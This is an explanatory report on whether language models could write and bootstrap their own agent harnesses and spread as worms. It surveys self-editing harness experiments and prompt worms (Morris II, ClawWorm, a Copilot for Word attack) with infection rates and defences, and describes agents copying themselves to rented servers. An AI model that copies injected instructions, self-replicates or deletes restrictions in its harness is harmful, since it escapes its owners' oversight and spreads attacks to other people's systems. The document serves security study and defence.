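# Whether a language model could write its own agent software and spread as a self-replicating worm

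## What the question asks: models, agent software and worms

A language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. Companies have built products such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another and runs there without a person's help. Since 2023, programmers and security researchers have asked whether a language model could become the core of a worm. This report examines the most demanding version of that question, which is whether a model could write the software that lets it act on a computer, start that software, and copy the whole system from machine to machine.

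The answer depends largely on what "the whole system" includes. People commonly use "the AI" to mean at least three separate things, and a worm of this kind would have to carry each of them with it or find it on the machines it reaches.

### A file, a server and a harness

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which can be stored on a disk as a file. Willison (2023), summarising a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives the example of Llama 70B, whose 70 billion weights take up two bytes each and make a file of 140 gigabytes. This file cannot run by itself, so copying or storing it produces no text.

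Generating text with a language model requires an inference server, a program that loads the weights into memory and computes the model's replies. The server splits the incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts the tokens into numbers, and multiplies these with the weights in a long series of steps. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The server picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation until the reply is complete. The code for this can be short. *A Go port of llama2.c*, a small open-source project, exports the weights to one file and loads them with a C program of about 500 lines. Commercial inference servers are much bigger, mainly because they have to be fast and serve many people at once. Even so, their code is very small compared with the weights, so a worm that carried its own model would mostly be copying weights.

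If a user sends an inference server only the request "list the files in this folder", the server returns text, and no program looks in the folder. The text may contain a command that would list the files if someone ran it, an apology for having no access to the folder, or a plausible list of files that don't exist.

That takes a harness, which is a program that sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in its replies and returns the results. Given the same request, the harness puts standing instructions in front of the user's sentence, along with a description of the available tools (say, one that runs a command on the computer), and sends everything to the inference server. This time the reply is a short structured message with the name of the tool and the command to run. The harness runs the command, as any program could, and gets back three file names. It adds these names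 to the conversation and sends the entire conversation to the server again, because the model has no memory between calls. The second reply is an ordinary sentence containing the three names and no further tool request, so the harness shows it to the user and stops.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in its developer guide *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own". Anthropic explains that some tools run on the user's side and others, such as web search, run on the provider's servers, but in both cases code outside the model runs them.

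People define "harness" and "scaffold" differently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts openly available models, was written after one of its writers heard many conflicting explanations of the two terms at a conference. It reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the execution loop, but also records a broader use in which the harness is everything except the model. This report uses "harness" in the broad sense but excludes the inference server, because a server needs the weights and usually powerful hardware, while a harness is a small program that runs almost anywhere. An agent is then a running system made of a model, a harness and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes, as most engineers do, that testing an agent means testing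 the harness and the model together.

### Worms before language models

A worm has to find another machine, get into it and start a copy of itself there, and the copy then does the same. A virus in the traditional sense attaches itself to a file or program and runs when a person opens it. Raconteur's *AI worms* makes the same distinction, describing worms as spreading across networks without human assistance, from the Morris worm of 1988 to WannaCry nearly three decades later. The term is used loosely, though, and most accounts call ILOVEYOU a worm even though it spread around the world in 2000 as an email attachment that people had to open.

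WannaCry is a useful example because its programmers gave it a fixed method of entry. It was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and in 2017 it spread between Windows computers using a single exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw to gain control of a machine), known as EternalBlue. So many computers had the flaw that this one method was enough for it to spread widely. Where an administrator had repaired the flaw, the exploit failed, and WannaCry could not find another way in. According to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*, worms before AI could only follow the instructions in their design.

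A language model could in principle loosen that restriction. A model can read a description of an unfamiliar machine and write a plan for it, and a harness can try the plan and return the results to the model. This is why people who study worms became interested in agents.

### Auto-GPT and a note from April 2023

Harnesses reached a wide public on 30 March 2023, when the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. According to Zvi's *On AutoGPT*, written at the time, the user set a goal, and the program used GPT-4 to generate and prioritize tasks, carried them out with plug-ins for web browsing and other access, and tracked its progress in an external memory. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described it as one of the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously.

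Two days after the release, Richards announced that Auto-GPT could now write its own code with GPT-4 and execute Python scripts, which would allow it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* qualified the self-improvement claim with "supposedly", and that caution was fair. Zvi wrote that the program had accomplished close to nothing and that, although some users found it handy for market research, it got distracted, went round in loops and left things half-finished. These judgments apply to GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 and to a harness design only a few weeks old. Zvi expected both to improve quickly.

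Zvi also reports that the venture capitalist behind a similar program, BabyAGI, had GPT-4 write the code for it. So a model had produced something like a harness almost as soon as harnesses became popular. It was a limited one, since Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, notes that the original BabyAGI did not execute the model's responses and that other developers added this later. The idea also came from a person, who asked for the code and put it to use.

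The idea of a worm appeared within about two weeks. *Could an LLM end up being the core part of a dangerous computer worm?*, a note posted on GitHub by a pseudonymous programmer, rain-1, is an early statement of it. (The note was online by 17 April, when another user copied it; the copy, rain-1's *WorLLMs* (2023), keeps the original file name.) The programmer had compiled information about WannaCry while it was spreading, and attributed much of its reach to that one widespread flaw. In the note, rain-1 considered what would happen if a worm did not depend on such luck, reasoning that models could already find and fix bugs and would soon be able to exploit simple vulnerabilities. Since many existing viruses use very simple algorithms, rain-1 argued, an agent containing a more advanced GPT might spread "by writing up new viruses on the fly".

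The rest of the note is about ways to stop such a worm. If it ran on ChatGPT, OpenAI could end it at once by revoking the key that gives access to the model. But people were already running smaller models on their own computers, from files of roughly 8 gigabytes, and no company could switch those off. If authorities blocked the download links, rain-1 suggested, an agent with the right tools could share the model files by torrent, which distributes large files among many computers without a central server. The note proposes kill switches and prompt injection (planting text in a model's input to redirect it) as defences, and rain-1 also submitted a kill switch to the Auto-GPT project.

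All of this was speculation, and rain-1 presented it as such, calling the agents of the day "somewhat weak". The note also says little about whether a model could write its own harness, which matters most here. The imagined worm already has one, some descendant of Auto-GPT that people have supplied with tools. rain-1 comes near the idea of a model producing its own software only once, remarking that the program for a language model can be as short as 60 lines of Python, so models might study and modify their own source code "if not at least deploy it remotely". Sixty lines can be enough to compute a model's replies, but they include neither the gigabytes of weights that the program has to load nor a harness.

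### Four claims under one name

The note moves between several ideas that people still call "AI worms". They need separating because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

In the most familiar case, a person asks a model to help write an ordinary worm, and the finished program then spreads by itself without a model, as WannaCry did. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is about the human attackers whom AI might help in this way. It identifies the supply of "elite exploits" as the bottleneck. These spread without user interaction, give extensive remote control of a machine and work against widely used software. Based on the report's risk model and a pilot survey from 2025, if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, the extra damage from data-destroying worms would plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. This serious risk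 doesn't depend on a model being able to run commands or move to another machine.

Another kind of worm is a conventional program that queries a model for part of its work while it spreads. A prototype from 2024 used a model to rewrite the worm's code at each replication, presumably to make copies harder to recognise, and to write persuasive emails that carried it onward. In *Comments on the "Synthetic Cancer - Augmenting Worms with LLMs" Paper*, davidrzs, one of its makers, puts the failure rate of the rewriting at about 50%, which repeated attempts could lower. A model's weights are too large for an email attachment, so the prototype had to reach a model over the network or download one after it arrived. It also relied on a person opening the attachment, so it is a worm only in the looser sense that includes ILOVEYOU. If a worm like this depends on a hosted model (one that runs on its provider's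 computers), the provider can cut off its access, which is rain-1's remedy.

That remedy does not work against a worm that carries its own model. Such a worm installs the weights and an inference server on machines it has taken over, and gets the model's replies from them. The laboratory worm that CleverHans Lab presented in 2026 is of this kind. It combines an agent framework with a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and infected machines too weak to run the model send their queries to infected machines that can. But the researchers supplied the framework. Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* says they connected a freely available model to software that could scan networks and carry out attacks, and the model interpreted the findings and chose the next step.

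The stronger claim at issue here is that a model writes its own harness and spreads with it. In the full version, the model writes the program that will carry out its requests, starts it, and then copies the weights, inference server, harness and instructions to another machine, where the copy can do the same again. If this is possible, someone who wants such a worm needs no ready-made agent framework, and defenders cannot count on recognising a familiar one, since each copy could in principle arrive with a different harness.

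The harness may be the easy part to write. *Scaffolded LLMs: Less Obvious Concerns*, an openly speculative 2023 essay on models with software around them, makes a similar case about self-modification. Neither people nor models can readily tell which of several billion weights to change for a given effect, whereas the surrounding software is divided into modules and much of its content is in plain language. The essay points out that a system with access to its own files could alter its instructions or swap one component for another without changing the network.

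Code that a model writes is only text until a program saves and runs it. The first agent software that a model writes for itself therefore needs an earlier program to start it, and somebody else must have provided that program. Programmers call the usual solution bootstrapping, in which a small starting program produces the larger program that replaces it.

Some readers will object that the question makes a category error, because a model computes text while the software around it does all the acting and copying, so a model is not the kind of thing that can spread. On this view, even a completely successful experiment would show only that software had spread with a model inside it.

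## Whether a model can write and start its own agent software

Even if a language model writes a complete and correct harness, a person or a program has to save the text as a file and tell the operating system to run it. If a person does this, the model has written the software but has not started it. If a program does it, that program is already a harness, however small, because it takes a model's reply and acts on it.

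So a model cannot start the first harness it uses. At best, it can write another and use the first to start it.

Compiler writers met the same problem around 1960. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can carry out. If programmers write the first compiler for a language in that same language, the processor cannot run it, because no program exists yet to translate it. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, traces the standard solution to Timothy Hart and Mike Levin, who built the first practical self-compiling Lisp compiler at MIT in 1962. Designers define the language, implement it on a system that already works, and use this implementation to compile the compiler. The compiler can then translate its own later versions without the original implementation.

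An agent that builds its own software would follow the same plan, with a small seed program as the borrowed system. Unlike a compiler, which needs only a processor once compiled, a harness needs a reply from an inference server at every turn. A worm that bootstrapped its harness could therefore discard the seed program, but it would still need the model's weights and a server to run them.

### The agent loop

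The seed can be tiny, because most harnesses have the same short program at their core:

```
put the instructions and the task into the context
repeat:
    send the context to the model and read the reply
    if the reply requests no tool, stop
    run the requested tool
    append the reply and the tool's result to the context
```

Each of these lines is easy to write. Programmers were sending requests over a network, looking for a field in a structured message, running a command and adding an item to a list long before language models existed. The loop also needs no code for planning, because the model's reply determines the next action. In a tutorial, *You Should Write An Agent*, Thomas Ptacek gave a model one tool, ping, which checks whether a machine on the network answers, and asked it to describe the connection to Google. The model requested pings to three different addresses and summarised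 the results, although Ptacek had written no code for trying several addresses.

Willison (2025) agreed with Ptacek that this is easy and called the simple agent loop the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the one-line program beginners traditionally write first. Tutorials like Ptacek's also put worked examples on the public web, and later models are presumably trained on them.

A working seed needs a little more than the six lines. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) used a seed of 49 lines of Python, with a system prompt of a few sentences, one tool that runs shell commands, and the loop. A practical harness doesn't need many more tools. Pi, the agent Eidhof used as a base for his experiments in *Self-Forking Agents*, has four, which read files, write files, edit files and run commands.

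Current coding agents can write programs far larger than a six-line agent loop. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a requirements document, a description of the interfaces and an empty folder, and asked for a complete project. The 17 tasks came from real open-source programs in six languages, and an agent got credit for a task only if every hidden test passed. The best of 18 combinations of model and harness solved 15 tasks. Picking the best of 18, with one run counted per task, somewhat overstates typical performance. But a six-line loop is so much simpler than a whole open-source project that the length of a harness is clearly not the obstacle. The agents all worked inside production harnesses, though, so the benchmark tests only their ability to write software.

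### From a seed to an independent harness

In a full bootstrap, a person supplies a seed program with one tool, the model uses that tool to write a fuller harness, and the seed starts the new harness, which then runs without the seed.

What the seed can lead to depends on its tool. Ptacek's ping tool could never produce a harness because it cannot save a file. A tool that runs shell commands is enough in principle, since it can create files, install software and start programs. But a bare seed breaks easily, and may crash before the model has finished writing the harness. Xu's seed passed the full output of every command to the model, so a single very long output could exceed the model's input limit and end the run. Across four models, between 4% and 7% of the seed's runs on a mixed set of tasks ended in an error. For one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% of runs on a second set of tasks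 did.

The model may write bad code for the fuller harness. Monperrus found that only recent top models could write a working agent from a specification, and that earlier or smaller models produced code that had invalid syntax or behaved wrongly. Wrong behaviour is the worse problem, because the code runs without producing an error message. Invalid syntax makes the program fail at once, and the seed returns an error message that the model can use to correct the code.

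The seed can start the new harness with one more shell command. The new program still has to find the libraries it needs, the address of the inference server and, for a hosted model, a valid access key. A simple command tool waits for each command to finish, but a harness may run for hours. Xu's seed sets no time limit, so it would wait for as long as the new harness ran. A seed that stopped slow commands might stop the new harness too.

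The last stage, passing the task to the new harness, is easy to overlook. The new harness starts with an empty context, and the plan so far exists only in the seed's conversation, so the model must have saved the instructions and the task in a file that the new harness reads. A sensible test is to shut the seed down and ask the successor to do everything the seed did, including writing another harness. A successor that can answer questions but can't edit files might seem to work, but it couldn't write the next harness, so replication would stop.

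Some designs avoid the handover by changing the seed while it runs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, or replacing parts of a running program in memory, and that Live-SWE-agent extends its own tools while working on a task. Xu notes that Live-SWE-agent starts with only a shell tool. These designs don't need to start a second program, but a bad edit damages the only harness the model has.

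### Three cases of a model writing an agent

Monperrus's experiment comes closest to the test just described. A language model first wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent, covering its command-line interface, its handling of errors and long conversations, and the tool loop. Monperrus gave this to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.6, with a one-line request to implement it in a single Python file. The resulting program worked without manual edits. He then ran that program with the same specification and the same request, and it wrote a second agent that also satisfied the specification. If *s* is the specification and *F* the act of implementing it with a given agent, the sequence is

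agent₀ = *F*(*s*, Claude Code)

agent₁ = *F*(*s*, agent₀)

Claude Code, the borrowed system, is not used after the first line. This is good evidence that a harness written by a model can be complete enough to write another harness.

Monperrus issued the request at each step and checked both programs by hand, so the bootstrap was not unattended. The seed was also a large commercial product, whereas the stages above start from a few dozen lines of code. The two programs are equivalent only in what the specification covers and may differ elsewhere, although he calls the agent a fixed point of the procedure.

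In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a compromised compiler can put the same hidden flaw into every compiler it later translates, without any trace in the source code. Monperrus argues that compromised model weights could likewise pass a flaw to every agent the model writes. Anyone checking such a system would have to inspect the weights as well as the latest harness, and weights are much harder to read.

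*llm-coding-agent 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) describes a second, less theoretical case. Willison prompted Claude Fable 5, running inside Claude Code, first to write a specification for a coding agent and then to build the agent on a software library he maintains. The model produced an agent with six tools, for listing, searching, reading, writing and editing files and for running commands, along with a programming interface he had not requested. Willison started the agent with a different model, GPT-5.5, and it wrote a small program that shows the time in large characters. His second prompt had also told Claude to test the agent occasionally with an OpenAI key, which requires starting it. One harness can therefore launch another, as the bootstrap requires, but here a large harness, Claude Code, launched a smaller one on a person's instructions.

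The third case is an anecdote from a 2026 Hacker News post. A developer who was writing a tutorial on agents described building all of an agent except the loop. The code sent the context to an OpenAI model, ran a tool call if the reply contained one, and stopped, so the developer had to call the function again for each further turn. The model's only tool was an interactive Python session. The developer told the model that the current folder held the code of an LLM agent, and asked it to look only at the Python files and determine what was missing. After "a few more instructions", the model wrote a loop function that the developer considered perfectly reasonable.

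The developer's conclusion that the agent had improved its own code is fair but limited, because the agent was told what kind of program it was, that something was missing and where to look. The post doesn't specify the further instructions or describe a run of the finished loop. The model added roughly the six lines above to a project that already had the model connection and the tool. The case is interesting mainly because it shows how little a seed needs to contain before a model can complete it.

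### Agents that rewrite the harness they run on

Researchers have done more systematic work on a related question, whether an agent can improve its own harness by editing it. The best-known early example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which starts with one coding agent that has a shell tool and a file-editing tool. In each of 80 rounds, an outer program picks an agent from an archive. That agent analyses logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own Python code, which yields a new agent. The outer program tests the new agent on programming tasks and discards it if it does not compile or can no longer edit code.

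The share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, where agents repair Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The model's weights did not change, nor did the outer program's rules for adding agents to the archive and choosing which one to modify next. Most of the useful changes were mundane, such as viewing files by line, replacing single passages instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best. Because these changes are in the software, they also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

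In one control experiment, the researchers removed the archive, so that each new version replaced the one before, and found that a poor edit made later improvements harder. A worm that rewrote its harness each time it spread to a new machine and kept no earlier versions would face the same difficulty, and it would have no outer program to filter out broken agents.

In the original system, a fixed procedure written by people told the agent what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (the median of five runs), a gain similar to the original system's. The method also worked outside programming. On a task of predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The first agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in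 the required format, and the researchers say that part of the early improvement came from learning to do so. The model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the selection rule were again fixed. The researchers say that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

These systems relied on an outer program to catch bad edits. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the outer program to analyze failures as well. It ran the agent on a set of tasks, grouped the failures by cause and passed the groups to the same model that had failed. The model proposed several small edits to its harness, and the program accepted an edit only if it raised the pass rate on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowered it on neither. Performance improved in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks,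 the smallest model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, went from 23.8% to 38.1% on tasks whose records it never saw. The second figure is probably slightly too high, because the program used scores on those same tasks to decide which edits to keep. Still, the result indicates that a fairly small model can improve its own harness when other software diagnoses the failures and tests the edits.

Xu removed most of that help. The model ran tasks from five benchmarks using the 49-line seed. Still running on that seed, it then received the complete records and a short request to improve the harness. The new version did the next round of tasks and made the next set of edits. The outer program made only a few formal checks, such as whether the new harness stayed within a limit on added lines and could complete a run with a mock model. It did not check whether the scores had gone up. After five rounds, the average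 success rates on tasks Xu had kept back were as follows.

| Model | 49-line seed | Harness built by engineers | Harness after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.75% | 58.88% (Claude Code) | 59.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.69% | 59.56% (Codex) | 60.64% (mean of three runs) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.18% | 54.33% (Claude Code) | 55.12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.47% | 54.77% (Codex) | 37.24% |

The two stronger models gained about five points and matched the harnesses that companies built for their products. GLM-5.3 matters most because its weights are public, so a worm could carry them. GLM-5.3-Flash's gain was small enough to be due to chance.

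In one of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs, the harness grew from 49 lines to 430. All four models added ways to shorten long command outputs, limit the running time of commands and compress the conversation history. The seed was so fragile because it lacked these features. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that Xu had not used during the rounds, Sol's score rose from 34% to 90%, mainly because long search results no longer ended the run. On the other four unused benchmarks, the new harness was about as good as the seed. Much of the models' improvement therefore came from repairing obvious gaps in a minimal program, which they would also have to do in a bootstrap.

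An agent can damage itself with code that runs without errors, as GPT-5.6 Luna did. It added a routine that deleted old parts of the conversation when the history grew too long. This sometimes removed information the model still needed, including users' requests, so runs became longer. Luna treated the longer runs as a sign of useless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. By the end, 31% of its runs exceeded the time limit, compared with 6% for the seed. The outer program accepted each version because it passed the formal checks.

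Sol made a similar mistake in a later phase, when a new rule made one category of tasks impossible to complete. So the stronger models can make these mistakes too, and a system without tests can pass a serious fault on to every later version.

Even Xu's design left an important part of the system outside the model's reach. A fixed execution interface called the model, executed the commands and recorded the runs, and the outer program started each new version. Xu recommends keeping safeguards there, because an agent that can edit its harness can also delete any restrictions written into it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, an overview of the field, likewise advise locking the grading scripts and logs so that an agent cannot raise its score by changing the test. These precautions are sensible in a laboratory, but they also mean that none of the four systems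 had to start its own successor and carry on without outside support.

### Writing, editing and copying

When people say an AI made its own harness, they may mean that it wrote one from scratch, edited one it was given, or copied one unchanged.

Copying a harness is the weakest evidence of a model's ability, because any program with permission to read and write files can do it. Worms copied themselves for decades without language models.

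There is strong evidence that models can edit existing agent software. In repeated experiments with several models, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors improved supplied harnesses, and the researchers measured the gains. The laboratory worm from CleverHans Lab is also an example of editing, because it repaired its own code but its makers had supplied the framework.

Monperrus and Willison have shown that a model can write a harness starting from an empty file, and Monperrus has also shown that such a harness can write another. Nobody has shown a model doing this when no harness existed beforehand, and it isn't possible, because there would be nothing to run the model's code. A person must therefore supply the first harness, which leaves open whether that person is the real actor.

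None of these experiments took a model through all four stages in one unattended run, in which a minimal seed starts a successor that keeps working after the seed is gone. This looks like a modest step for the strongest models, since the separate parts already work. The evidence is weaker for smaller models, which more computers can run. Monperrus reports that they failed at the writing stage, and the small Qwen model succeeded at editing only with a lot of help.

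A worm's builder would also have little reason to require the full bootstrap. A 49-line harness takes up a few kilobytes at most. Copying it unchanged is quicker than having a model write a new one on every machine, and it avoids the risk of the kind of mistake Luna made. The ability to write a harness would matter mainly where the supplied one did not work or defenders had learned to recognise it.

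## Spreading by copying text and agent files, without the model

An agent that uses a hosted model can multiply without the model being copied. If someone installs the same harness, instructions and access key on ten machines, the result is ten agents that all call the same model. Each agent's conversation and notes stay on its own machine, so the ten can end up doing quite different things.

How much the worm has to copy depends on what the destination already has. If a machine already runs an agent, a paragraph of text may be enough. An empty rented server needs a harness, the agent files and access to a model. On a computer that came with a model installed, a small program that calls that model is enough.

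### Morris II

A prompt worm is text that makes an agent pass the same text on to other agents. It relies on prompt injection, which works because a model receives its owner's instructions and outside content, such as an incoming email, as one run of text. The model can then follow text in the email as if it came from the owner.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented what they called the first worm aimed at applications built on generative models, and named it Morris II after the 1988 Morris worm. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages in a database and add related ones to the model's input when drafting a reply. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Nassi's account of how it spreads. An attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model, and the assistant stores it. When the assistant later retrieves that email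 to answer another message, the model follows the instructions and puts private details from the user's emails into the reply, along with a copy of the instructions. The reply goes to a new person, whose assistant stores it too.

Only text moves between computers in this cycle. The email system delivers it like any other message, and the recipient already has a harness, a model and an access key.

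The 2024 tests covered three models (Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA) and two malicious tasks, sending spam and extracting personal data. A January 2025 revision used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside review of this and similar attacks, reports that the revised study followed the text over 20 hops. At the end, the text was still copying itself and doing its task nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The conference version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected assistant infected 20 more within one to three days, a rate that must depend on how much email people send.

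According to the review, Morris II proved the idea feasible, but the researchers built the email programs themselves. The attack also needs an assistant that stores and retrieves messages automatically, and in some of the tested set-ups a person still had to send the draft. The researchers' detector, which looked for replies unusually similar to the incoming text, caught every worm message in their test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. Similarity is a natural sign to check for because a prompt worm has to reproduce itself in its output.

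### ClawWorm

Morris II's text had an effect only when a database search retrieved it. A prompt worm is more persistent if it gets into an agent's own files. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular in early 2026, stores an agent's character and working rules in the text files SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, respectively. The harness loads both into the model's input at the start of every session. OpenClaw agents can also run commands, edit files and exchange messages with people and other agents.

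In March 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues built a prompt worm for this framework, which they describe in *ClawWorm*. An infected agent persuades another agent in a shared chat to add the worm's text to its own files. The next time the second agent starts, it reads the text as part of its standing instructions, carries out the attacker's task, and begins passing the text on in its ordinary conversations.

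The text could arrive through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. The researchers combined each route with three payloads (the harmful tasks the text carries), which collected information about the machine, wasted its computing resources, or fetched further instructions from the attacker. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of four models, for a total of 1,800 trials. A trial succeeded only if the text was in the agent's files, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent then included the text in its answer to a routine message. Overall, 64.5% of trials succeeded.

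The latest version of *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth model, Nemotron-3-Super, which brings the total to 2,250 trials and the success rate to 63%. The overall results for the original four models are unchanged.

| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
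| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |

The success rate varied by a factor of two between models, and by almost as much between routes. Most web pages and direct messages failed against GLM-5, but the add-on succeeded nine times out of ten, presumably because set-up instructions are a normal part of installing software. The last column shows the effect of letting an infected agent try up to three times. DeepSeek-V3.2 often complied with a request it had previously refused.

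Kimi-K2.5 let the text into its files in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but the payload ran in only 48%, because the model often refused the commands. The researchers call agents that pass the text on without running the payload "asymptomatic carriers", and an owner who watched only for harmful commands would miss them.

These trials succeeded if an agent sent the text out, but a worm also needs the next agent to accept it. The researchers tested this separately with 90 chains of agents, stopping each after five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops with the add-on, 4.1 with a web page, and 3.0 with direct messages. The add-on and the web page stay the same however many agents recommend them, but the model has to write the text out again in each direct message, and the wording became vaguer and less commanding with each copy. These chains appear to have run on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's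 default model and the most compliant of the five, so chains of more resistant agents would probably be shorter.

All the agents ran on one physical computer, with default settings and a simulated chat channel. The chat had no people to notice a strange request and no other traffic to distract the agents from it. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates in real use.

### From a success rate to an outbreak

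Zhang and colleagues also use their infection rates to estimate how an outbreak would spread among the roughly 40,000 active OpenClaw agents. If an infected agent meets *k* others in each round of contacts and infects each with probability *p*, it causes *k* × *p* new infections per round at the start of an outbreak. With *k* = 5, that is 4.2 new infections per round for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5.

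In the March version, infection was permanent, so every agent in the model eventually became infected. In the later version, owners can clean their agents. If they clean 5% of infected agents per round, the infected share settles at 95–97%, and if they clean half, it settles at 37–58%. These figures are not reliable forecasts, because the five contacts are an assumption and the infection rates come from laboratory tests without people.

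A single average can also hide an outbreak when agents differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives an invented example with well-connected agents and more isolated ones. Before anyone removes the infection, an infected connected agent infects an average of 0.75 connected and 0.40 isolated agents, and an infected isolated agent infects 0.55 connected and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone, the infection would die out, because each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. But the 0.40 isolated agents infect other isolated agents, bringing the total to 0.40 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.73, and these infect 0.73 × 0.55 = 0.40 connected agents. Each infected connected agent thus leads to 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15 new infected connected agents, and the infection grows. Protecting only the well-connected agents might therefore not be enough.

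### Defences, and prompt worms outside the laboratory

OpenClaw already has a setting that stopped the worm completely. It confines the agent's tools to a sandbox, a temporary environment whose changes disappear at the end of the session, so the text never reaches the real agent files. Limiting which commands the agent could run stopped the payloads but barely reduced the copying. Written warnings in the agent files helped only somewhat. The most specific one reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues found the sandbox setting in none of 82 readable configuration files on GitHub, but only a minority of those files came from active deployments, so this is weak evidence of how most owners set up their agents.

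A study by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL found written warnings far more effective than they were in the OpenClaw tests. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), a report in a Russian security magazine, says that a single paragraph about "mind viruses" in the system prompt almost stopped the spread. The researchers then spent 15 rounds refining the self-spreading text against Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of more than 150 variants infected more than one agent in a chain. The models and attacks were different, which may explain the gap. The wording probably mattered too, because this warning named the threat itself. In the OpenClaw tests, the warning and the worm's text were also often in the same file, and the model gave them equal authority.

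The same study, *Mind Viruses* (2026), looked for text that would spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It reports one mild success, which the researchers call cheating because a script, instead of the agent, copied the text into the agent's files. The resulting posts infected the next agent about 60% of the time. The researchers did not test whether the text spread any further, and concluded that a very powerful mind virus in the wild was currently very unlikely.

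Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes an attack by Håkon Måløy on a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. When someone uses an infected document as a source, Copilot follows hidden instructions in it and copies them into the new document. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, but two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days but withheld the hidden text. The attack needs a person to reuse each document, so it is closer to ILOVEYOU, which needed people to open an email attachment, than to WannaCry, which spread without user action.

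A model can also write the text of a prompt worm. In the Anthropic and EPFL study, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 wrote nearly all of the texts because Claude models refused. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for attacking its own models, had found text that made agents copy it into emails, files and code comments. Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that this happened only in simulations and that the published examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents. Even so, writing a prompt worm is much easier for a model than writing a harness, because the worm uses the victim's harness, which is already running.

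### Agents that copy themselves

A prompt worm takes over agents that other people have set up. An agent could instead start copies of itself on new machines. People who worry about this call such an agent a personality self-replicator. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute considered agents that copy themselves while using a hosted model. The concern took its present form in early 2026, when OpenClaw showed how small such an agent is.

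About 50 KB of text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. Everything else is public code. Even with a long history and a to-do list, the files might come to 1 MB, which a slow home connection can upload in about a second. A large model's weights can be a million times bigger. A copy of the files running on the same model should behave much like the original, though whether it is the same agent is debatable.

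In a harmless example, Alice asks her OpenClaw agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its own files across and starts the new agent. By morning there are two agents with the same character and instructions. Each step is routine for a current model. Alice asked for the copy, pays for it and can delete it.

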